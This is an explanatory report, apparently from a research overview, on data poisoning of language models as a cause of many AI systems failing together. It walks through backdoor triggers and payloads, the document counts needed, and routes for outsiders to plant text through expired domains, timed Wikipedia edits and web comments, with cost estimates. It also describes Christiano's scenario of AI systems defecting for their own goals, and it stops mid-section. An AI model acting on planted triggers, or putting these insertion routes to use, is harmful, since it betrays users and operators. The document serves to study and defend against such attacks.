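# Data poisoning as a route to synchronized failure of many AI systems

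## What is data poisoning, and how could it make many AI systems fail at once?

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters documents in a machine-learning model's training data so that the finished model misbehaves. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines it as an attack in which the attacker controls part of the training data. NIST lists separately attacks that edit a model's internal parameters directly and attacks that hide instructions in a web page or document that a finished model then reads.

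Many organizations now build on the same few models, and developers train those models on much the same text. A single act of poisoning might therefore plant the same fault in many systems, and a single event might trigger it in all of them. This is a larger worry than an attack on one model in one product, because the owner can withdraw that product.

### How a backdoor works

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant or an agent. Developers show it example answers to imitate, collect human judgments about which of two answers is better, and adjust the model towards the preferred kind. Poisoned data can enter at either stage, because anyone can publish a web page that may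 end up in a pretraining set, and post-training data sometimes comes from large numbers of outside contributors.

The backdoor is the type of poisoning that matters most for simultaneous failure. It is a planted behavior that appears only when the model encounters a particular trigger, such as a word, a string of characters, a date or a situation. The payload is what the model does in response.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) give a harmless example in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They took an open language model halfway through its pretraining and continued training it on a mixture of ordinary and poisoned text. The poisoned text taught the model to switch from English to German after a certain string. The string is the trigger and the change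 of language is the payload. The team measured how often the model switched when the trigger was present (the attack success rate, with each generated text counting as one attempt), how often it stayed in English without the trigger, and how often it stayed in English after a string that resembled the trigger. Right after poisoning, the attack success rate was almost perfect, and the other two scores did not fall.

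That combination makes backdoors hard for testers to detect, because someone who examines the model without knowing the trigger sees an ordinary English-speaking model. The same mechanism could in principle deliver a more harmful payload than a change of language, though harmful payloads may not be as easy to plant.

### Failing often, failing alike and failing together

Synchronized failure means that many AI systems fail so close together that their operators don't have time to repair or replace them one by one. It is easy to confuse with two more familiar problems.

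Synchronized failure means that many systems fail at the same time, which differs from frequent failure and from similar failure. An assistant that gets one answer in twenty wrong fails frequently, but its errors affect different users at different times, and other systems keep working. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani 2022) examines similar failure among decision-makers whose systems share parts, and uses the term "outcome homogenization" for cases where the same person gets a bad result from all of them. An applicant rejected by every employer's software has suffered a serious wrong, but the rejections may arrive months apart, and no employer's operations stop.

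Nuclear engineers have had to define synchronized failure precisely for decades, because a reactor's backup equipment must not fail along with the equipment it backs up. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2007 manual, *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System*, sets four criteria for a common-cause failure. Two or more components must fail, or have a deficiency that would make them fail on demand. The failures must occur close enough in time to put the plant's safety function in doubt. They must share a single cause and a "coupling mechanism", the condition that exposes several components to that cause. And they must lie within the components under study. The manual treats timing as essential because failures from one cause matter little for reliability if they are spread out enough that the equipment can still do its job when needed.

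In one of the manual's examples, which closely resembles poisoning, two pressure relief valves failed to open because someone had set both to respond at too high a pressure. Such a fault can go unnoticed until the pressure rises, which exposes it in both valves at once. A backdoor is likewise present in the model from training onwards but has no effect until the trigger arrives. The trigger corresponds to the rise in pressure. In the manual's terms, the poisoned text is the root cause, and the shared model or shared data is the coupling mechanism.

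### Why a common cause changes the odds

Suppose five organizations each run an AI system that has a 1% chance of failing in any given week, independently of the others. The chance that all five fail in the same week is 0.01^5, or 10^-10, which is about once in 190 million years. Now suppose the five systems share a defect that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being triggered in any week and causes all five to fail when it is. Joint failure now has a probability of about 10^-3, or about once in 19 years, which makes it ten million times more likely.

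Each system's weekly failure rate has risen only from 1% to about 1.1%, a change that an operator watching one system would be unlikely to notice. The danger is that many systems can now fail at once, which testing each system separately would not reveal.

The result holds even if the defect is unreliable. If each system has only a one-half probability of failing when the defect fires, all five fail together in about one firing out of thirty, and joint failure is still about 300,000 times more likely than if the systems failed independently. The 1 in 1,000 figure, however, is only an illustration. Nobody knows the corresponding number for poisoned AI systems, and most of the disagreement about the risk is about how small that number is.

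The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. A developer might filter the training data, then rely on post-training, then test the model before release, hoping that each step will catch faults the earlier ones missed. Dung and Mai examine this strategy of "defense in depth" for AI alignment techniques in general, and point out that its success depends on how correlated the failures of the different protections are. If three safeguards all miss a behavior for the same reason, such as never encountering the trigger, they give little more protection than one.

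### A crisis without a saboteur

The fear that automated systems might fail together, and that society might not recover, is older than the current interest in data poisoning. Its best-known statement is *What failure looks like*, by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019). In the second of its two scenarios, training produces some systems that seek influence for its own sake. They score well in training because doing good work is a good way to gain influence, and they remain useful for a long time. Occasionally one fails badly and people repair the damage. If people are good at catching small failures, they may never get a medium-sized one as a warning.

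Meanwhile, dependence on automation grows until "we could not recover from a correlated automation failure". Christiano expects this failure to begin during a period of heightened vulnerability, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. In his scenario, a local shock causes a few automated systems to fail. Their failure makes the shock worse, which exposes more systems to conditions outside their training, and frightened people add to the damage. The scenario involves two causes, both of which are rival explanations to poisoning for simultaneous failure. One is strategic defection, in which AI systems with their own goals stop cooperating once they judge it to be to their advantage. The other is distribution shift, in which conditions change beyond what training prepared a model for.

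Neither scenario requires a saboteur. When readers on the forum LessWrong argued over what to call such scenarios, in the thread *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"*, one objected that "failure by enemy action" sounded more like a malicious human "injecting some extra misalignment" into an AI. Data poisoning adds such a human. The systems then need only a planted response to a trigger, not goals of their own. Because the attacker chooses the trigger, the failure doesn't depend on a crisis such as a war or a flood.

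*What failure looks like* distinguishes its catastrophe from an ordinary accident by what remains afterwards, "a bunch of powerful influence-seeking systems" that people probably cannot get rid of. A backdoored model would not resist removal, so its operators could switch it off if they had something to replace it with. Data poisoning could therefore cause a catastrophe only if people depended heavily on the affected systems, as Christiano's scenario assumes. Otherwise, a synchronized failure would be an outage, perhaps an expensive one.

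### Shared models and shared data

Since 2019, several groups of researchers have identified the parts that AI systems share as a source of correlated failure. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) treats "unexpected, correlated shocks" as the familiar worry about many firms using one algorithm. It shows that even without a shock, two firms that share an algorithm can make worse decisions overall. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) explicitly links shared models to poisoning. It describes a foundation model, which is a large model trained on broad data that others adapt to many uses, as a single point of failure for everything built on it. Its first example is that poisoned training data might also affect all the applications adapted from the model.

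Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, extend the point to AI agents that act on people's behalf and deal with one another. Only well-funded developers can afford to train the most capable models, so many agents are likely to run on a few similar ones and share their failure modes, security holes and biases. The paper adds that different developers' training sets overlap heavily, and that models increasingly learn from text written by other models. It also mentions that agents which learn from their dealings with each other could secretly poison each other's training data. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, argue that outwardly different models can have the same weaknesses because they share data and training methods, or because one was trained on another's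 outputs. However, their evidence concerns hostile inputs to finished models, not behavior planted during training.

Early evidence on how strong the coupling is points both ways. On fairness benchmarks, Bommasani found that sharing training data reliably made systems fail the same individuals. Sharing a foundation model gave mixed results, which depended heavily on how developers had adapted it. Systems built on the same model can therefore behave differently if companies adapt it in different ways. Good performance doesn't always require uniformity either. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) reviews work on the "Rashomon effect", the finding that many tasks have many equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. Developers are pushed towards a few models largely by the cost of training them.

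A saboteur could therefore try to make many systems fail at once in two ways. One is to poison a single model that thousands of organizations use, which links their failures about as closely as possible. The other is to get the same text into several developers' training data and hope that each of their models learns the same thing from it.

### The chain of conditions

For poisoning to cause a serious synchronized failure, seven things must all happen. Someone has to try. The text has to enter the training data, the model has to learn the behavior from it, and the behavior has to survive post-training. Nobody must find it. The trigger then has to reach many systems together, and the payload has to do serious harm. The probability of the whole is a product, in which the upright bar means "given that":

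```
P(serious synchronized failure through poisoning) =
    P(someone tries)
  × P(the text enters the training data | someone tries)
  × P(the model learns the behavior | the text enters)
  × P(the behavior survives post-training | the model learns it)
  × P(nobody finds it | it survives)
  × P(the trigger reaches many systems together | nobody finds it)
  × P(the payload does serious harm | the trigger reaches them)
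```

Each line after the first is conditional on all the lines above it, not just the previous one. NRC applies the same rule to pairs of failing components. The chance that A and B both fail is the chance that A fails times the chance that B fails given that A has failed. You can use the plain chance that B fails only if the two failures are independent.

The conditions for a successful poisoning attack are not independent, so multiplying their average probabilities can produce a large error. Suppose nine in ten attempts come from amateurs, who have a 1% chance of getting their text into the training data and a 1% chance of making the behavior stick. The tenth comes from a skilled group with a 90% chance at each step. The average success rate across all attempts is about 10% for each step, and multiplying the two averages gives about 1%. The actual chance that an attempt passes both steps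 is about 8%, because nearly all the attempts that pass the first step are the skilled group's, and those usually pass the second as well.

The factors in an estimate of this risk can also depend on each other in ways that work against the attacker. A very rare trigger helps hide a backdoor from testers, but it is also less likely to appear in many systems on the same day. Planting more text so that models learn the backdoor more reliably gives defenders more to find. An estimate that assumed the attacker's best case for each factor separately would describe an attack that nobody could carry out.

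Conditional probabilities also fit the available evidence. Souly and colleagues put the poisoned text into the training data themselves, so their results help show whether a model learns a behavior once the text is in the data, but not whether an outsider could have put it there.

Multiplying this many probabilities makes the result sensitive to each guess. If someone does try and each of the remaining six conditions has a 90% probability, the attack succeeds about half the time; at 50% each, it succeeds less than 2% of the time. This calculation also covers only one attempt. If a hundred attempts each had an independent 0.1% chance of success, there would be close to a 10% chance that at least one succeeded. But a filter that stops one attempt may well stop the rest.

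People who take the risk seriously stress that the early steps look easy. Anyone can publish on the web, 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues, and a great many applications now rely on a few models. Skeptics reply that all seven conditions must hold, and that the attacker must commit to the poisoned text before the defenders inspect the data and the model. Anthropic, which took part in the same experiments, gives this second point as its reason for calling poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", and thinks the main limit on attackers is access to the training data, not the number of documents they need.

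## How much poisoned text is needed, and can an outsider get it into training data?

The difficulty of an attack depends on how many poisoned documents a model must be trained on to learn the planted behavior, and on what share of the text that an outsider plants on the web ends up in training data. If an attack needs 250 documents, the attacker has to plant only a few hundred pages if most of them get through, but about 250,000 if one in a thousand does. Researchers have measured these two quantities separately, with different payloads and kinds of text, so combining them takes some care.

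### What 250 documents did

Earlier research usually stated the amount of poisoned text as a percentage, and commonly assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the pretraining data. That is a modest amount of text for a small experimental model but an enormous amount for a large one, because developers train larger models on more text. A widely used rule of thumb, Chinchilla scaling, recommends about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model). A model with 13 billion parameters would then train on 260 billion tokens. To control 0.1% of them, the attacker would have to supply 260 million tokens, which works out to about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. If an attack's success depended on the percentage, poisoning would get harder as training sets grew.

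Souly and colleagues tested this by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the models and their training sets grew. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on twice that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Training each of the 24 resulting set-ups with three different random seeds produced 72 models.

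The payload was random text. Security researchers call this a denial-of-service attack, since it makes the model useless whenever the trigger is present. Anthropic says the team chose this attack partly because they could measure it directly on a pretrained model. Many other payloads, such as insecure code, show up reliably only after further training for the relevant task.

The team measured success by having each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and comparing the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 30 means that each token was about as hard to predict as a choice among 30 equally likely tokens. The team counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text is noticeably degraded at that level.

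The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250. By the end of training, perplexity had risen by about 240 in the smallest model and by roughly 400 to 500 in the other three. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. They made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's data, a share 22 times as large, but the effect there was, if anything, weaker.

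The 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models responded normally to the trigger until they had been trained on roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and then their responses to it deteriorated abruptly. The 100-document runs therefore ended at about the point where the effect began in the others. There is probably nothing special about 250. The team tried only three doses, so the minimum for this payload could be anywhere between 100 and 250. The result is also an average over 300 prompts rather than an attack success rate, so the trigger may have done little on some prompts even though the average rose a lot.

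### Why the number of documents may matter more than their share

Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which could make up for the extra clean text that dilutes the poison. But their data suggest that this is not the whole explanation. When they increased the clean text fourfold, from half the recommended amount to double, without making the model larger, the backdoor still appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents.

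A simpler explanation fits those runs, though they do not prove it. The trigger almost never occurs in ordinary text, so clean documents contain nothing that contradicts the planted association. If so, adding clean text should weaken a backdoor much less when the trigger is rare than when it is an everyday word, because ordinary text would contain thousands of counterexamples to the everyday word. This explanation can't be quite right, though, since the team found that a long stretch of purely clean training slowly weakens a backdoor.

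In the experiments with the switch from English to German, attack success also depended on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share of the data. The team varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5% and found similar success rates whenever the models had seen the same number of poisoned samples. Models learn in steps, adjusting their parameters after each batch of texts, and when the team put more poison into each batch, the model needed more poisoned samples in total. The team's tentative explanation is that the model needs a certain number of separate learning steps that include poison. An outsider's poison would be thinly scattered, so it would need fewer documents than poison concentrated in a few batches.

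These runs do not show that 250 documents would also be enough for the language switch. In one variant, the team trained the model on fully poisoned batches at three points in its training, and the attack success rate became high after about four batches each time. Each batch held 1,024 samples, so four batches contained roughly 4,100 poisoned samples. Some of the difference from 250 must come from the inefficient packing, but the experiment can't show how much.

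The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a model imitates example answers. Souly and colleagues trained two finished chat models to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones were needed. This behavior is more harmful than producing gibberish, but planting it this way requires access to a developer's fine-tuning data, which someone posting on the web does not have.

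### Larger models and harder payloads

People who accept the measurements disagree about how far the pattern extends. Souly and colleagues argue that attacks get easier as training sets grow, because there are more places to plant text while the amount of poisoned text needed stays about the same. Anthropic, reporting on the same experiments, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviors, such as inserting flaws into code or bypassing safety guardrails, which earlier work had found harder to plant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a study of how attackers might compromise AI agents, also notes limits. The payload was gibberish, the largest model was much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the experiment does not show that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data.

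Some direct evidence also suggests that harder payloads need more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) tested backdoors that make an AI agent issue hidden calls to its software tools. It reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, using between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples. A run counted as successful if the backdoor's attack success rate reached 90%. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. But no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up almost half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. Near the boundary, the outcome depended on the random seed.

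This can't be compared directly with the 250 documents, since fine-tuning differs from pretraining and a 90% success rate is a stricter test than a visible loss of coherence. Still, it shows that the number of poisoned examples needed can stay nearly constant at a value other than 250. That value may depend on the behavior the attacker wants to produce.

The most serious payload that anyone has planted through pretraining data alone supports the same conclusion. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained agents that would run an attacker's command on the user's computer. With poison at 0.1% of the pretraining data, their strongest agent produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7% of triggered prompts. That dose is about 500,000 documents, calculated from the paper's figure of 2,500 documents for 0.0005%. With only 2,500 documents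 and a weaker type of trigger, the command appeared on 1.4% of prompts, again with 32 attempts at each and in a single training run. The same trigger reached 20% at the 0.1% dose.

The two experiments used similar amounts of poison if we count tokens rather than documents. We calculate that the poisoned documents averaged about 200 tokens in the agent experiment and 1,680 in the gibberish experiment. The agent experiment's 2,500 documents therefore contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish. But the backdoor was faint in the agent experiment and robust in the gibberish experiment. This may be partly because Hu and colleagues tested their agents after complete post-training, while Souly and colleagues tested their models before any.

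### What access cost in 2023

All of these teams put the poison into the training data themselves. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an outsider with little money could do this.

One was in large collections of captioned images. To avoid storage costs and copyright trouble, publishers often distribute only a list of web addresses, and each user downloads the pictures. Some of the domains later expire, and whoever buys one can serve different pictures to everyone who downloads the collection afterwards. At 2023 prices, control of 0.01% of the images in either of two popular collections, LAION-400M and COYO-700M, would have cost less than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, that works out to about 40,000 images. In the team's private test, 1,000 substituted images were enough to make a model misclassify a chosen picture 60%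 of the time.

To check whether anyone still downloaded these collections from the original addresses, they bought several expired domains, served no pictures from them, and over six months counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

The other route was Wikipedia, which matters more for language models. Developers use periodic copies of Wikipedia rather than the live site. If a vandal can predict roughly when an article will be copied, an edit made shortly beforehand stays in the copy even if a volunteer removes it from the site minutes later. Without making any edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's documents, based on how accurately they could predict the copying times and how quickly volunteers had reversed past edits. For other languages, the estimate ranged from about 1% to 25%, with a median of 8.2%.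 The figures ignore edit-rate limits and account bans, which the team expected to keep a real attacker well below these estimates.

The team looked for signs that someone had already used the expired-domain method on two of the image collections and found none. They also warned the publishers, and six of the collections then added cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that let a user reject any picture that has changed. This blocks the attack but also excludes many harmless images. In one older collection, 2.9 million images were still online but only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints, mostly, it seems, because website owners had resized or re-encoded the others.

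So the $60 price is a historical figure for images, and it no longer applies to users who check the fingerprints. For the Wikipedia estimate, Carlini and colleagues followed a malicious edit as far as the official copy but did not test whether it would survive developers' later filtering. Wikipedia is also a small target now, accounting for 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training set that the Allen Institute for AI built for its Olmo models. Most of the rest comes from the wider web.

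### Following a web comment into a training set

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, took up the wider web. They considered an attacker who owns no websites and has no inside knowledge, but can post comments under other people's articles. They then estimated the probability that such a comment ends up in a finished training set, by splitting it into stages in much the same way as the chain of conditions for the whole attack:

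```
P(comment reaches the training set) =
    P(the page accepts comments)               3.4%
  × P(text extraction keeps the comment)      71.9%
  × P(the page survives the filters)           5.5%
  = about 0.13%
```

For the first number, they examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the text in open training sets. They detected comment sections on 3.4% of the pages.

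Web pages are mostly code, menus and other clutter, so developers use software to extract the readable text. To test whether this software keeps comments, the team replaced real comments in archived pages with invented ones of about 38 words, without posting anything on a live site. The software kept 71.9% of the invented comments.

The last number, 5.5%, is the product of three pass rates. The team ran the extracted pages through the filters published by Dolma 3's developers. Simple rules about length, repetition and blocked sites let through 28.8% of the pages. Of those, 40.4% passed a test for English, and 47.1% of the English pages passed a classifier that scores writing quality. A filter for duplicate documents made no difference.

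An attacker's chance of getting a planted comment past these filters seems to depend mainly on the page and only a little on the comment. Of the pages with their original comments, 7.2% survived, so the filters reject most web pages of this kind whatever the comments contain. Survival did not improve significantly when a language model revised the planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters.

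The 0.13% estimate may be too high, because a page with a comment section may not accept comments from strangers. In a larger sample of 372,883 such pages, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429, or 23%, allowed posting without an account. Websites also have spam filters and moderators that can't be seen in an archived page, and the team ran no live test because one could have harmed real sites and their users. The estimate may instead be too low for a real attacker, who would choose which pages to target, because it describes a page chosen at random. It also rests on one filtering pipeline, and commercial developers' crawlers and filters may be stricter or looser.

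*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) fills part of this gap with evidence from the live web. It looked at tools that website owners use to try to sabotage AI crawlers. One of them, Nepenthes, traps a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages. Common Crawl archived 53 of these pages in 2025, and one ended up in FineWeb, a training set that anyone can download. Of the 53, 34 came from the same crawl as that page. A reconstruction of FineWeb's filtering kept 3.0% of the archived maze pages, so about one of the 34 would be expected to get through.

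This was junk text that people put on their own websites, not a backdoor. But it shows that outsiders' text can reach a released training set, and the 3.0% is close to the 5.5% that Graf and colleagues found with a different set of filters. Filters for computer code may be more permissive. *Anti-AI in the Wild* reports that 93.6% of the code from another sabotage tool passed one such pipeline, although an audit found defects in about two-thirds of the code it examined.

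### Where planted text gets lost

Graf and colleagues also tried automated advertising, which lets anyone buy space on thousands of sites without the owners' approval, but this method did not work. They examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's archive and found no text advertisements. Most of the slots (92.9%) were empty, because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and the archive stores pages without running them.

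They then visited 10,000 pages with software that does run the scripts. Most of the slots now filled, but three-quarters of them showed the advertisement inside a sealed frame that the text extraction cannot read. The few slots that did yield text contained none from an advertiser. Websites isolate advertisements for other reasons, but doing so also keeps the advertisements out of training data.

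Planted text can also disappear when developers use a language model to rephrase web pages in cleaner prose before training, as some do. Graf and colleagues took several types of poisoned page that had passed all the filters and had a model rephrase them paragraph by paragraph. The poison survived in 1.2% of the pages with gibberish and 1.0% of the pages that taught a model to repeat its instructions. In pages that taught a model to answer harmful requests, the harmful content survived 70% of the time, but the trigger survived only 6.7% of the time. Plain claims, such as that one company's products are better than another's, survived in 65.3% of pages.

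When a language model is asked to tidy up a paragraph, it drops the strange string of characters that would trigger a backdoor but keeps the opinion. This lowers the risk of synchronized failure, because a false belief that is always present gives an attacker no control over timing. Rewriting may not remove every backdoor, though. Hu and colleagues used a different kind of document, and nobody has reported how well those documents survive rephrasing.

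### What a dose would cost

If each attempt to insert a document into the training set succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker who needs *n* documents there must make about *n*/*p* attempts. At *p* = 0.13%, inserting 250 documents requires attempts on about 190,000 pages. The table applies the same arithmetic to the agent backdoor. Its last column is 3.4% of the one before it. None of the teams ran these attacks.

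| Payload | Documents in training set | Pages to try | Comments to post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | 250 | about 190,000 | about 6,500 |
| Agent command, weaker trigger, 1.4% success in 32 attempts | 2,500 | about 1.9 million | about 65,000 |
| Agent command, stronger trigger, 92.7% success in 32 attempts | about 500,000 | nearly 400 million | about 13 million |

The table includes the last column because "attempts" slightly overstates the work. About 97% of 190,000 random pages have no comment section, and a program can skip those quickly, so the attacker mainly has to post about 6,500 comments. If the attacker uses only sites that require no account, the number of pages to search rises to more than 800,000, but the number of comments stays the same. Graf and colleagues think automated posting can reach 100,000 to 1 million pages, which seems right for the first row of the table.

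That row has two problems, however. The first is that a 38-word comment is about 50 tokens, while documents in the gibberish experiment averaged about 1,680. Souly and colleagues used documents of the same average length in all their pretraining runs, so their results don't show whether a model needs 250 documents or 420,000 tokens. If it needs the tokens, the attacker must get about 8,400 comments into the training set, which means trying about 6.5 million pages and posting over 200,000 comments (arithmetic). The second is that the developer may rephrase all its web text. If only 1.2% of the gibberish survives that, the attacker must try about 16 million pages to get even 250 documents into the training set.

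The third row would take far more effort. Thirteen million comments with related content would be one of the larger spam campaigns on the web, and both website owners and the developer would have to miss it. But 500,000 documents, the number that gave the strongest result, may be far more than that result requires. The smallest number that would work as well is unknown. Hu and colleagues tested each smaller amount only once, and with the weaker trigger, about 50,000 documents did slightly worse than 2,500, which they attribute to chance. The evidence establishes that a mild payload takes little effort. A payload that could do serious damage might take anything from the work of one determined person to a project that probably nobody could hide.

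### Access as the attacker's main limit

Anthropic considers the finding about document counts more useful to defenders than to attackers, because it thinks an attacker's main limit is getting text into the training data. It notes that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned page "could always simply make the webpage bigger."

The point about access is sound, and the comment estimate supports it, since more than 99% of random attempts fail. The example of one huge page is less convincing. In the language-switch experiments, concentrating the poison made it less effective, apparently because the model has to be trained on it in many separate steps. One huge page might therefore have less effect than the same text spread over hundreds of small ones, unless the developer's software splits the page and scatters the pieces. If it does have less effect, the number of places an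 attacker can reach matters as well as the amount of text, and the finding that a few hundred documents may be enough is more useful to an attacker than Anthropic acknowledges.

An attacker could reach many developers at once through Common Crawl, which supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3 and all of those in FineWeb and DCLM, another open training set. Comments that placed 250 poisoned documents in one of these sets would be on pages that the others draw on too. The same pages would not have to survive every developer's filters, as long as a few hundred got through each time. At survival rates of 3% to 5%, a campaign large enough for one developer would be nearly large enough for several. This assumes that each developer trains on most of the archive. A developer that used a tenth of it would pick up only about a tenth of the poison, and the experiments so far suggest that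 25 poisoned documents would have no effect on its model.

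## Does a planted behavior survive the training that follows?

Developers choose or pay for the data used in post-training, and someone who plants text on the web has no influence over it. According to the washout objection, this training weakens or removes whatever the poison taught, so few backdoors would reach users. Souly and colleagues do not rule this out, since they acknowledge that they did not demonstrate an attack that persists through realistic post-training.

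In experiments, some planted behaviors nearly disappear after a couple of thousand clean examples, while others persist almost unchanged through every stage of post-training. The usual argument that they survive is that clean post-training data, like clean web text, rarely contains the trigger and so cannot correct the model's response to it.

### What each stage could do to a backdoor

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers. Each example makes one answer more probable for one prompt, but it also changes the model's responses to similar prompts. A model that has learned to refuse a thousand harmful requests will probably refuse another one even if it ends in a few strange words. Fine-tuning can therefore weaken a backdoor even if the trigger never appears in the examples, as long as the examples are close enough to the situation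 in which the backdoor acts.

Preference training, which uses judgments about pairs of answers, comes next. In direct preference optimization (DPO), developers adjust the model so that the better answer becomes more probable relative to the worse one. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate "reward model" to predict the judgments, and then adjusts the language model to maximize this quantity:

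```
average score from the reward model
  − β × (distance from the model as it was before this stage)
```

The penalty, whose strength is β, keeps the model from producing odd text that happens to score well. It also keeps the model close to its starting point, which may contain a backdoor. DPO includes a similar restraint.

Some developers then add reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as writing a command that must produce a certain result. The model attempts each task several times, and training reinforces the attempts that pass. Since the model learns only from its own attempts, a backdoor that is never triggered during this training causes no failures to correct. If it were triggered, the attempt would fail and training would discourage the behavior. In principle, this is more likely with a trigger made of ordinary words than with a rare string, because ordinary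 words may appear in clean data by chance.

### Sleeper Agents and the first pretraining tests

*Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), is the best-known evidence that a planted behavior can survive later training. They fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to carry backdoors, one of which inserted flaws into code, and then applied standard safety training. The backdoors persisted, particularly in larger models and in models trained to reason in hidden text before answering. Souly and colleagues note that supervised fine-tuning was the most effective countermeasure there, especially for smaller models.

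However, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) points out that *Sleeper Agents* added its backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. Its results show what can happen once a model has learned a backdoor thoroughly, but they leave open whether scattered web pages can teach one that thoroughly.

Zhang and colleagues put poisoned data in the pretraining set. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then put the models through supervised fine-tuning and DPO, using data meant to make them helpful and safe. They tested four planted behaviors separately, and three survived this later training.

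The gibberish backdoor survived best. After both stages of post-training, poisoned models produced gibberish in up to 100% of single responses to triggered prompts. The effect was still clear when the team cut the poison to 0.001% of the data, about a million tokens. That is two to three times the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents of the later gibberish experiment, so a backdoor planted with those 250 documents might well survive light post-training. The comparison is rough because the earlier poison was short sample conversations, not long documents.

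A second backdoor made the model repeat its prompt, which could expose private instructions. With this backdoor, models with more than a billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack, counting the best of up to ten attempts. The team also planted biased product recommendations and factual errors that needed no trigger, and the poisoned models still leaned towards the planted answers after post-training.

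The jailbreak backdoor, which was meant to make the model obey harmful requests, did not measurably survive. A safety classifier rated the poisoned models no less safe than clean ones. The trigger still often made responses incoherent, so some effect of the poisoning evidently remained. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which received only 5% of the training given to the original models of this design, may have been too weak to produce coherent harmful answers in the first place.

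### How quickly clean training wears a backdoor down

More pretraining on clean text removes a backdoor slowly. Souly and colleagues took models that switched to German almost every time the trigger appeared and continued their pretraining without poison for at least 1,700 steps, a little over 1% of the model's full pretraining. The attack success rate declined throughout. In one run it fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further drop of a given size took several times as much training as the one before. Models poisoned on different schedules lost the behavior at different speeds, and the team could not say why.

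This kind of washout probably offers developers little protection, because poison is unlikely to arrive only at the start of pretraining. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through pretraining, on average only about 0.4% of it comes after the last one.

Clean fine-tuning weakened backdoors much faster. When Souly and colleagues planted a jailbreak backdoor at the start of fine-tuning and followed it with harmless instructions, the attack success rate fell almost to zero within 100,000 clean examples. To imitate safety training, they also taught the language-switching models to answer German questions in English. About 2,000 such examples cut the pretraining backdoor's success rate to nearly zero. In GPT-3.5-turbo, which had acquired its backdoor during fine-tuning, 50 to 100 examples greatly reduced the success rate but did not remove the backdoor completely.

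This last test favors the defender. The German text stood in for harmful content, which developers know they should train models not to produce. But they would have no reason to train against a sudden switch to German, or against any other payload they had not thought of.

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, found that later training removed a planted behavior about as thoroughly in a more realistic setup. They planted a jailbreak backdoor while fine-tuning four models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters. Poisoning 2% of the examples that taught refusal, about 90 examples, made the models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Reinforcement learning from clean human preferences then reduced compliance to near zero at every model size. DPO on clean data did the same to a backdoor planted with about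 a quarter as many poisoned examples.

The backdoor came back when the same attacker also poisoned the preference data, even with doses too small to have the same effect alone. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without eliminating it. Their combined attacks also fit a simpler explanation, that poisoned preference data keeps the backdoor in use during training, so the training never removes it. In either case, the attacker needs access to the developer's preference data.

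These results appear to contradict *Sleeper Agents*, but the two backdoors were tested against different training. The preference data in the 2026 experiment consisted of harmful requests with better and worse responses, so it trained the models directly against the payload.

### A preference that faded and a command that did not

Two teams published results in 2026 on poison planted in pretraining, and they seem to disagree about both persistence and model size.

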